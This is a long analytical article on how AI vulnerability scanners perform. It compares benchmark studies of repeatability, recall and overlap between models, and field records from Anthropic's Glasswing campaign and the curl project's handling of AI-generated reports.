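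When an alert from a rule-based scanner disappears after a patch, the code no longer matches the rule. This doesn't prove that the code is safe, and the scanner may miss other flaws every time it runs, but the answer is at least dependable. A team using a model needs a better test of a patch than another scan. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a bug-finding system from IBM Research. The system attacks the patched program, then removes the patch and attacks again. The attack must fail the first time and succeed the second, which rules out a broken build as the only reason it failed. This test works only for flaws that have a reproducer.

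### How much identical scans differ

*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out test attacks, reports that two customers repeated a scan with the same code and model version and got different numbers of findings. The paper attributes the difference to the random choices a model makes as it writes. Lowering a setting called temperature makes each choice more predictable, but a long scan contains many choices. If each has at most a 99% chance of coming out the same way twice, a scan with 500 choices has less than a 1% chance of following the same path again (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%). If ordinary software makes half of those choices instead, the chance is at most about 8%.

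Two scans can take different paths and still produce the same report. The paper therefore recommends comparing the reports by dividing the number of findings in both by the number in at least one. Two reports of ten findings each that share six would score 6 ÷ 14, or 43%.

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three identical runs. Gemini came close, but the researchers compare the other models' chance of finding the known flaw to a coin flip. Wu and colleagues scanned the Python image library Pillow ten times with their system and got 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. Their system uses ordinary program analysis to list the places the model should check, so a fixed list evidently doesn't make the results repeatable.

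Real findings may be more stable than false ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. They work for Snyk and used the 44 findings of Snyk Code as the reference. When a configuration reported one of these findings, it usually did so in all five runs (134 of 158 cases). The models also made 161 reports that were not on the reference list, and 80 of these appeared in only one of the five runs.

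Part of this contrast comes from the counting method. A report matched Snyk's list if it named the right kind of flaw, regardless of the location it gave. Extra reports counted as different findings if their line numbers differed. A model that reported the same problem at line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next would therefore look inconsistent only if the problem was missing from Snyk's list.

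Consistent results can also be wrong. In one of the applications, all 25 model runs reported SQL injection in a function that prints the query but never sends it to a database. In another, however, all 25 reported a SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed and that the authors think is probably real. On the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort got the same score five times and each time missed every path traversal flaw on the reference list.

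### Semgrep's test of five models on 27 IDORs

Semgrep tested both repeatability and the overlap between models in July 2026. For Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), its researchers chose one repository with 27 known IDORs, the most difficult of the four in its benchmark. They scanned it five times with each of five general models and with the company's own product, Semgrep Multimodal. They wanted to know whether the models recognise a missing ownership check or only react to code that looks familiar, and they used four measures:

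- For the counterfactual measure, Semgrep repairs a flaw that the model has reported, for instance by adding a condition that the file must belong to the logged-in user. The report should then disappear.
- For the metamorphic measure, Semgrep replaces the names in the code with meaningless ones, so that `get_file_by_id` might become `mv8`. The flaw is still there, so the model should still report it.
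- Selectivity measures whether the model leaves safe look-alikes alone. One example is a function that lacks an ownership check but that only administrators can call.
- Stability and coverage measure whether the same flaws turn up in each scan, and how many different flaws the five scans find in total.

Every model had a perfect score on the counterfactual measure, and selectivity was at least 0.97. The other results varied more:

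| Model | Score after renaming | Stability | Recall per scan | Recall of five scans combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 16% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 14% | 22% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 16% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 15% | 15% |
| Semgrep Multimodal (Opus 4.6) | 0.78 | 0.93 | 21% | 22% |

Semgrep concludes that the models reason soundly about the flaws they report. The selectivity results support this, but the counterfactual test provides weaker evidence for the less stable models. Kimi reported some flaws in only one or two of five scans, so a report could disappear after a repair by chance, as in the earlier example of the failed patch. Semgrep does not describe a correction for this. The scores after renaming are based on only four to seven flaws per model, so they have wide margins of error. A lower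 score also doesn't necessarily indicate bad reasoning, because names are legitimate evidence about who should be allowed to see a record.

The five general models had almost the same recall in a single scan. Repeating the scan raised Kimi's total from about four flaws to seven, while GPT-5.5 found the same four every time. GPT-5.5 would therefore be better for checking whether a known flaw has returned, and Kimi would be better for a team that can run several scans and wants to find as many flaws as possible.

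Together, the five general models found eight of the 27 flaws, only one more than Kimi found alone. All five found four of these, and only some found the other four. Semgrep Multimodal found two of the 19 flaws that all five missed. Its combined recall of 22% corresponds to six flaws, so it must have missed four of the eight that the general models found.

Semgrep's researchers read the code at each missed location. About half of the missed flaws were hard because the access check should have been spread over several steps of a request. The others looked easy. The models found the missing check when the code served files, but overlooked the same mistake when it served documents, prompts or tools. Semgrep attributes this to tutorials, which use insecure file downloads as the standard example of an IDOR, so the models learned to recognise that example better than the general mistake. This explanation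 fits the results, but nobody tested it, for instance by rewriting the document code to serve files.

Semgrep also suggests that a smarter model wouldn't solve the problem, but later results make this doubtful. In its own August test, on its wider set of repositories, Claude Opus 5 had more than twice the recall of Opus 4.8. Ubl and Dodds (2026), in *DeepsecBench*, tested models on 231 known flaws in 50 files of a codebase they keep secret. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 found 13 of the flaws and Opus 5 found 65. The best result, by GPT-5.6 Sol, was only 71, or 30.7%. Ubl and Dodds work for Vercel, which sells access to all of these models, so it has little reason to favour one. A newer version doesn't always help, however. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, GLM-5.3 had a recall of 13.9% on IDORs, compared with 16.0% for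 GLM-5.2.

The July study covers one repository that Semgrep chose because it was hard, and the company says recall is higher on its other targets. Each model also ran in a different harness, so some of the differences in stability may not come from the models.

### Echo's comparison of three models

In November 2026 the security company Echo published a study with nearly the opposite result. It ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects (two Java libraries and a JavaScript package), using the same harness and checking process. According to *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026), the models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker could not reach, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two,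 and one by all three.

One of the flaws shows how models come to miss different things. A malformed 512-byte input can crash any service that uses the JavaScript package to add files to an archive. Only Mythos caught this flaw. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie, quoted in Smith (2026), *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, says GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for another kind of attack.

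The scans cost about $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Mythos. Mythos produced the most findings that passed the checks, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on one project, and GLM-5.3 found issues that neither of the others reported. For the price of one Mythos scan, a team could have run GLM-5.3 nearly 14 times. Echo did not test whether that many runs would have found more.

The models' severity ratings were unreliable. They rated 55 of the 121 issues High or Critical, and Echo tried to exploit all 55:

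| Result of the exploit test | Issues |
|---|---|
| Severity confirmed | 31 |
| Worked, but did much less damage than the model claimed | 11 |
| Did not work | 13 |

The models also rated one issue in the JavaScript package differently. GLM-5.3 rated it Critical and Mythos rated it High, while GPT-5.6 Sol classed it as documented behaviour, not a flaw. Echo checked it and rated it Low. The company announced that 26% of findings kept a High or Critical rating, which is 31 of all 121. Saggie considers 31 of 55, or 56%, the fairer figure, because the other 66 issues were never rated High or Critical. By either figure, these ratings survived checking much less often than those Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, which human reviewers usually confirmed.

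GLM-5.3 also wrote the exploits that Echo used to check every model's findings, even though Echo found it the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. A working exploit is good evidence of a flaw no matter which model wrote it. But a flaw may be real even if the exploit fails, so some of the 13 failures could be GLM-5.3's mistakes.

Two smaller comparisons also found that models report different issues. Japan's AI Safety Institute had three models examine the same program once each, and they reported 15, 13 and 13 issues. Its *AI Experiment Notes* warns against ranking the models by these totals, because the first model had split similar problems into separate findings. The models also differed in which problems they reported and the severity they assigned. In SRLabs' *beyond fable*, four models reported flaws in 53 categories, only two of which were reported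 by all four. SRLabs counted categories rather than confirmed flaws, so false alarms may account for some of the differences.

### Bugs that agents report and bugs that maintainers fix

A team also needs to know whether people would bother to fix the flaws a model finds. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, studied this for software bugs in general. They took 20 open-source repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs already present in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked coding agents to find bugs in the old code.

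The agents found less than 1% of these bugs when simply asked to audit the whole repository. The researchers therefore split the code into 740 small groups of files and gave each to a separate agent session, which raised recall roughly tenfold. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort did best, but it still found only 20.8% of the bugs, for $1,185.

At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed, but most of the others were not false. A panel of models judged about 85% of the sampled findings valid. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. The researcher thus confirmed 75% of the findings they could decide on, so the panel may have been somewhat generous.

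The agents found a different mix of bugs from the one the maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle a supported kind of input made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment, or only to someone looking at the output, were also more common among the fixes. Paina and colleagues suggest that people notice failures while using software, whereas agents mostly read the code.

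They estimate that, at the current pace, maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid bugs unfixed for at least ten years. Even a precise scanner can therefore create a lot of work for a buyer that nobody wants to do. The result may not fully apply to vulnerabilities, which teams have stronger reasons to fix than ordinary bugs. Only 15 of the maintainers' fixes concerned missing or weak login and permission checks.

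### Why adding models helped in one study and not in the other

In Semgrep's July study, the best model found seven flaws, and four additional models added one more. In Echo's study, any one model working alone would have missed most of the issues. Semgrep's earlier *Needles and haystacks*, from April 2026, came closer to Echo's conclusion, recommending a variety of models after a test with eight runs per model.

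Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies counted. Semgrep scored models against a fixed list of 27 flaws of one kind, so a model got no credit for finding a real flaw that wasn't on the list. Echo counted any flaw that passed its checks. Models can differ much more under Echo's method, and some of those differences are false reports. Two models seldom report the same nonexistent flaw, so any false reports that passed Echo's checks are probably among the 100 issues that only one model found.

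PROBE shows both patterns in the same data. Another model found a bug on the maintainers' list 87% of the time when GPT-5.6 Luna had found it in all nine of the runs examined, but only 5% of the time when Luna had never found it. The models therefore largely agree on the listed bugs, as in Semgrep's study. But on average only 57% of all the findings in one Luna run also appeared in another. Each run produced about 2,800 findings, and ten runs together produced 7,472 different ones. Paina and colleagues describe this as a stable core of findings that turn up in most runs and a very large number that turn up rarely. Tests scored against a short list of well-understood flaws mostly measure the core, while an open-ended search also collects the rare findings.

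Extra scans can still help when the list of bugs is fixed. Combining five runs of another model, Muse Spark 1.3, raised recall of the maintainers' bugs from 15.9% to 26.7%. Combining three models also helped in the earlier study of code changes that introduced vulnerabilities. PentesterLab (2026) reports a similar result from the security vendor Aikido, which ran ten models three times each on 32 recently published flaws and found that combining each model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most models. Semgrep's gain was probably very small partly because it tested a single kind of flaw in a repository where the models missed the same instances.

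Echo's design may exaggerate the differences between models. Each model scanned each project only once, so the results don't show how much two scans by the same model would have differed. Echo's counts imply that each model reported about 48 issues on average, of which any one other model reported only about 8, or 16%. In PROBE, two runs of the same model shared 57% or 63% of their findings. The higher overlap suggests that the choice of model matters, but PROBE's harness made every run cover all the files. Echo's models evidently skipped some of the code, so even two runs of the same model could have differed a great deal.

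How an agent searches may matter as much as which model it uses. PentesterLab also describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and let them divide up the search of 15 open-source projects. These agents found many issues that agents working on separate assignments missed, and the two groups' findings overlapped little.

Japan AISI suggests that teams look first at the issues that several models agree on. This is reasonable because agreement is some evidence that a finding is real. In PROBE, keeping only the findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs raised the share matching maintainers' fixes from 7.0% to 10.5%. However, filtering out issues that only one model found would have removed 100 of the 121 issues in Echo's results, including the archive flaw that only Mythos found.

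### Estimating the flaws that no model found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a few surveys. If most species appear in only one survey, the surveys have probably missed many others. A standard formula called Chao2 uses the number of surveys (m), the number of species seen in exactly one of them (Q₁) and the number seen in exactly two (Q₂):

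unseen species ≈ (m − 1)/m × Q₁² ÷ (2 × Q₂)

Echo did not publish such an estimate, but its counts are enough to make one. If each model is a survey and each issue a species, then

(2/3) × 100² ÷ (2 × 20) ≈ 167

By this calculation, the three models missed about 167 issues. There would be 288 in total, of which the models reported 42%.

The formula's assumptions are doubtful here, because it treats every recorded issue as real and Echo tried to exploit only 55 of its 121. The formula squares the number of issues found by only one model, so false reports among them have a large effect. If 30 of the 100 such issues were false, the estimate would fall from 167 to 82. Unrecognised duplicates also inflate the estimate. If ten flaws had each appeared twice among the 100 under different descriptions, the corrected counts would be 80 issues found by one model and 30 found by two, and the estimate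 would be 71.

Chao2 also treats the surveys as independent and interchangeable. Models that learned from similar text and run in the same harness may find the same flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the models have different strengths, their findings overlap less and the estimate is too high. Echo's data can't show which effect is larger, and three surveys are very few for this kind of formula.

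More scans with a single system give a better basis for an estimate. From ten scans of Pillow, Wu and colleagues estimated that their system could reach about 302 findings, up from the 243 it had reported. They warn that the estimate is not the number of flaws in Pillow, since some findings may be false and the system can't detect every kind of flaw.

PROBE's data raise doubts about whether such a total exists. The statistical model that best fits its repeated runs has no upper limit on the number of different findings, and the last five of the ten Luna runs still added 1,783 new ones. A repository contains a finite number of bugs, so if the list keeps growing without limit, false reports must eventually make up most of it.

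## Field records: large scanning campaigns and the maintainers who received the reports

When a scan covers thousands of programs, people have to find the real flaws in a growing list of reports, and the number they can check limits how many get repaired. Anthropic publishes the fullest record of such work. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects early access to its Mythos models so they can repair their software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports the flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, often as volunteers.

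These campaigns test models on software that people use, and the maintainers have no product to promote. Recall is unknown, as it is for any working software, but the records show how many reports were correct and how many led to fixes.

### Anthropic's campaign, from candidate to patch

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produces, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms working with Anthropic reproduce some candidates, decide whether each is a real bug and how severe it is, and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends others to the maintainers without this check, sometimes because a project has asked for everything.

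The first public totals date from 22 May 2026. Coopersmith (2026) relayed some of them to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the counts for the earlier stages. The November totals come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
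|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | about 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by the project | 97 | 629 |

(The May figure for reviewed findings follows from the 90.8% that reviewers judged valid at the time.)

Outside firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports, so the reports are not a subset of the 6,009 findings that the firms judged valid. The other 3,225 reports (63%) went out without this review. Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives, although it calls all 5,087 "vulnerabilities" in its headline count. More than 4,100 of the valid findings had not gone out through the reviewed route. Some were probably duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic says it also holds many confirmed bugs that it has not had the capacity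 to report.

Anthropic's best-known figure is its "true positive rate" of 94.2%, or 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates that the firms reviewed. This is precision, and it covers only 17% of all candidates. The firms first review findings that appear to be of critical or high severity, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 unreviewed candidates.

The 94.2% rate also depends on a generous definition of "valid", which includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is seldom reachable. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. The rate is decent evidence that Claude's reports usually describe real bugs, but a team choosing a scanner also needs to know what share of the reports it would act on, which is lower.

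Reviewers confirm the bugs more often than their severity ratings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid, but only 62.4% both valid and high or critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Echo's exploit tests also suggested that severity was overrated. The 91.5% isn't typical of everything Claude finds, because Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most severe.

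### VulnCheck's criticism and the replies to it

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who has tracked the campaign since it began, calls the result "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had marked only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Garrity traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 that had appeared in 2026 by then. Attackers had exploited two of the 442.

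The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list that is separate from the dashboard's totals. An entry in the ledger starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the full details of a finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that nobody has altered them. Until then, outsiders can see at most a status, some dates and the severity ratings. Garrity writes that Anthropic has made 7,349 findings public, but most of them don't yet show which program is affected.

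The dashboard shows 629 patched findings, nearly three times the ledger's figure. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sources in *Glasswing* and concluded that VulnCheck had picked the less favourable number. Garrity had already noticed the mismatch in September, when he found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and took it as a sign of careless record-keeping. Over the next two months the dashboard's count rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15, so his claim that fixes have stalled depends entirely on the ledger.

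VulnCheck's tally of 442 CVEs also suggests that 217 is too low a count of fixes, because maintainers usually publish a CVE together with a fix. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. Delay is one possible cause, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and withholds the details of a finding until the disclosure window closes. This window normally ends 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

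The larger number is still low. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days, some projects fix bugs without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has since weakened. By November the 1,596 reports sent before 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those early reports, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch. (Anthropic has since struck out some reports as duplicates, so the true share could be somewhat lower.)

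The count of 629 has errors in both directions. Anthropic searches for unannounced fixes with Claude and may miss some. But it also counts any patch that arrives after its report, even if the maintainers wrote it because somebody else had reported the same bug. Garrity found 18 cases in which a project had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. With thousands of findings waiting, this will probably happen more often.

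Garrity also doubts the 94.2%, because the ledger now marks 1,654 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. It seems odd for a precision figure to rise while so many entries drop out. Most of the duplicates, however, seem to have been among the reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without review. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number of these reports at nearly 5,000 by early October. The dashboard showed 3,225 by 2 November, and Anthropic says the number fell because it had stopped counting duplicates and withdrawn reports. Adding the 1,654 duplicates back gives 4,879, close to the October figure. If most of the duplicates did come from the unreviewed reports, they hardly affect the firms' precision figure, but maintainers received about 1,650 reports of bugs that Anthropic had already sent them under another entry.

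Poireault's article makes a different mistake by describing the 5,276 ledger entries left after these deductions as validated, unique vulnerabilities. Most are reports that no outside firm had checked.

One of the two exploited flaws, an SQL injection in the publishing software Ghost (CVE-2026-26980), let a visitor read the database without logging in. The number of exploited flaws is hard to interpret. Attackers may have used only two of the 442 because the flaws were unimportant, as Garrity suspects, or because projects fixed them before attackers knew about them, which was the purpose of the campaign. The share of CVEs is also a weak measure, because 503 of the 733 advisories on Anthropic's dashboard are GitHub advisories, and some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

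Both sides have an interest in the outcome. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities matter, so it gains if raw findings look like noise, and Garrity's September article ends with an advertisement. Anthropic gains from large totals. Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is better supported than his count of fixes, and the best evidence for it comes from curl.

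### The curl case

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, in more than twenty billion installations. Its 176,000 lines of C code have had unusually thorough testing. For years the maintainers have run several static analysers all the time, used the strictest compiler warnings and fuzzed the code. Several AI scanners have since examined curl, and the same small team judged their reports, which makes the reports easier to compare than most field records.

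curl's maintainers used specialised AI products first. From about the second half of 2025, they used AISLE and ZeroPath, two security products that include language models, and later OpenAI's Codex Security. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reports that these tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. He doesn't split these figures by product.

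The older tools had missed these bugs despite running on the same code throughout. Stenberg concludes that AI analysers are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser. They can detect code that contradicts the comment above it or departs from a network protocol's specification. They can also draw on information about how curl should call other libraries, and analyse code for platforms on which the team can't run its usual analysers.

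The curl project still uses static analysers and fuzzing, so its record cannot show what a project would lose by dropping them. These tools catch some bugs before a release, and those bugs are no longer there for a model to find. A scan of mature code therefore measures only what a model adds to the tools the project already uses.

#### Mythos in May

In May 2026, somebody with access to Mythos used it to scan curl and sent Stenberg the report. Stenberg had been promised his own access through Glasswing, but it was delayed. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the curl security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already describes the behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly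 any false positives.

Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing" because he saw no sign that it found more than earlier AI tools had. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports the opposing view, that the result reflects curl's security more than the model's ability. Stenberg partly agrees, because the first AI tools had already removed the easier bugs.

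The next release tests both explanations. curl 8.21.0 came out on 24 June with 18 CVEs, a record for the project, and six of them came from AISLE (2026). Most of the 18 flaws were probably in the code when Mythos scanned it seven weeks earlier. If all of them were, the scan found one of the 18, or about 6%. curl evidently had more flaws than the Mythos result implied. AISLE suggests that Stenberg's article set off a wave of research. If so, the extra flaws partly reflect how many people were looking, whereas one person ran the Mythos scan once. Stenberg also guesses that the scan used a high threshold for certainty, which would have reduced false alarms but missed more flaws.

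#### An empty list in August

On 24 August Stenberg wrote that three CVEs were pending for the next release, that Mythos had reported no others, and that the Codex Security list was empty. AISLE then ran its own system on curl and filed 29 reports. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), six became CVEs. Fort writes for AISLE, but the outcome fits curl's own records, since Stenberg announced nine CVEs with version 8.22.0, the three already pending plus six more.

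The scans took place within days of each other, so this is the closest thing in the field records to a comparison on the same code, but it isn't enough to rank the products. Mythos and Codex Security had already scanned curl, and the maintainers had been fixing what they reported, so only flaws that both had missed were left. If AISLE had gone first, Mythos might have found some of what AISLE missed. The number of runs each system had and what they cost are also unknown. Stenberg also credits AISLE's "team of skilled humans", so the six CVEs are the work of both the product and the people behind it.

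Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that Stenberg calls one of the worst in curl for a long time (CVE-2026-92392). Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic had not yet launched. The curl project rated its severity high, a rating it had given only two other published flaws since 2021.

A malicious server can exploit the flaw by pausing an upload from curl, sending part of a reply and then cancelling the transfer. curl releases the memory it set aside for the transfer but keeps a pointer to it. When curl later cleans up, new data from the server can land in that memory, and curl may treat part of the data as the address of code to run. An attack needs an upload of roughly the right size and detailed knowledge of the victim's system, so Stenberg expects most attempts would only crash the program.

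The flaw was almost certainly already in the code in August, when two scanners reported nothing and AISLE filed 29 reports. The May report had found no memory errors and attributed this to curl's defences. As with the repeated scans, finding nothing was weak evidence that the code had no flaws, even in a program this well tested.

By October, *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credited AISLE's tools and engineers with 35 curl CVEs in about a year, more than any other group or person had found. AISLE says it found 18 of the 22 vulnerabilities fixed in curl 8.23.0, which was released that month.

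#### OSS Scanner in November

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner on 8 October. Enrolled projects get free, repeated scans by Anthropic's strongest models and receive the reports without human review. Anthropic says this is because its own capacity is limited. By then it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities.

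In an early trial, penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit.

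curl joined because Anthropic had found the high-severity flaw, as Stenberg explained in his weekly letter. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities in curl, one rated medium and 44 low. It came with reproducers and often a suggested patch, along with 23 further bugs that Anthropic didn't class as vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg gives the team's verdict on the 45:

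| Verdict of the curl team | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low in severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The incorrect report described the problem in reverse, and its patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. VulnCheck published an interim count of 34 reports, of which 19 were rejected, six were confirmed and nine were still open. Stenberg's later count replaces it.

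OSS Scanner's precision on curl was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if all real bugs do. The second figure is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, which also counts real bugs that a project wouldn't treat as security problems. Much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's numbers and the maintainers' experience may come from this difference in definition. The trial's result was probably also better because it covered only findings rated high or critical.

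Stenberg also found that the scanner was "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the scanner's reports, compared with about 43% of other reports to curl during 2026. Part of the difference is because curl had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, since so many reports described combinations of options nobody would use. Stenberg notes that users had never run into most of these bugs. PROBE found a similar difference between the bugs agents report and those maintainers fix.

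#### Ranking the scanners

With the scans side by side, the specialised product doesn't look more precise than the general model:

| Scan of curl | Reported vulnerabilities | Confirmed by curl | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Mythos and Codex Security, 24 August | 0 | 0 | – |
| AISLE, late August | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 11% |

AISLE's advantage is the number of flaws it has found over the year. Some of that must come from effort, because several of its engineers worked on curl for months, and some may come from its harness or the models in it. No one ran AISLE and a general model on the same version of curl with the same budget, so it is unclear how much each of these contributed. But AISLE still found six vulnerabilities in August, when curl's team had access to the strongest general model, which counts against the idea that a team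 with that access has no more use for a specialised product.

AISLE's long audit, in turn, did not find the high-severity flaw before Anthropic did, and OSS Scanner later found five more vulnerabilities. Stenberg counts 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026. Anthropic's scans found at least seven of them. Nearly all the recent reports, whoever sent them, involved AI in some way.

### The backlog of unrepaired flaws

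From 22 May to 2 November, Anthropic's list of candidates grew by about 640 a week. Anthropic reported about 150 a week to maintainers, and projects patched about 23. At that rate, projects would take nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reported findings with no known patch, even if no more arrived. This is a rough estimate, since patches lag behind reports and maintainers will decide never to fix some of the bugs. But the gap between reports and patches is far too large for delays in the records to account for all of it.

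In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design patches. High- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. OSS Scanner removes Anthropic's bottleneck by having projects check the reports themselves. Anthropic says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and projects can pause it or leave.

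The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports during July, a pause that Stenberg describes as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, they have handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that others can help, although this also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. Two weeks after the 45 reports arrived, eleven of the bugs they described were still unfixed.

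Stenberg writes that invented AI reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that the new problem is a high volume of mostly accurate ones. He finds them much too long. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix from the report. The models do supply good reproducers, which used to be difficult for reporters to create.

For a buyer, the cost of a scan includes the time spent assessing its reports. If each report takes two hours to assess, the 45 reports would have taken curl 90 hours, or 18 hours for each confirmed vulnerability. AISLE's 29 reports would have taken just under ten hours for each confirmed vulnerability. The two-hour figure is an assumption, but on any realistic figure, assessing the reports can easily cost more than the model's computing time. A scanner that reports fewer ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities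 may be worth paying for even if it finds no additional vulnerabilities.

Maintainers seem to fix more of an AI scanner's findings when someone has checked them and attached proof. Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a small AI scanning service that does both before a maintainer sees a finding. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% for Anthropic's campaign. Both averaged seven or eight reports per project, so the number of reports doesn't explain the gap. However, 15 projects are a small sample, and Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison.

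### Companies that scan their own code

The open-source dashboard leaves out the flaws that Glasswing's partners find in their own products. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair these without telling anyone, which is another reason VulnCheck's count understates the programme's findings. Anthropic said in May that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high or critical vulnerabilities. Outsiders cannot easily assess this total, because they have no list of the flaws and do not know how many of the severity ratings were confirmed.

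Two partners' results are more specific. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff consider the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed all 271, which makes its result stronger evidence than a count of findings. The comparison with the older model is less reliable, because the code had changed between versions and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

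Other partners' records show that they are fixing more vulnerabilities, but don't separate the effect of Mythos from that of their other tools and staff. Palo Alto Networks, itself a security vendor, put out a release with over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft expects its patch releases to "continue trending larger for some time", and Oracle is finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before.

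The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that the foundation's teams scanned 230 repositories with Claude Mythos 5 in three days in August 2026. Threat models that people had reviewed beforehand cut the cost by about a fifth. The foundation was still passing the findings on to its projects when it described the work, so it isn't yet clear how many were real.

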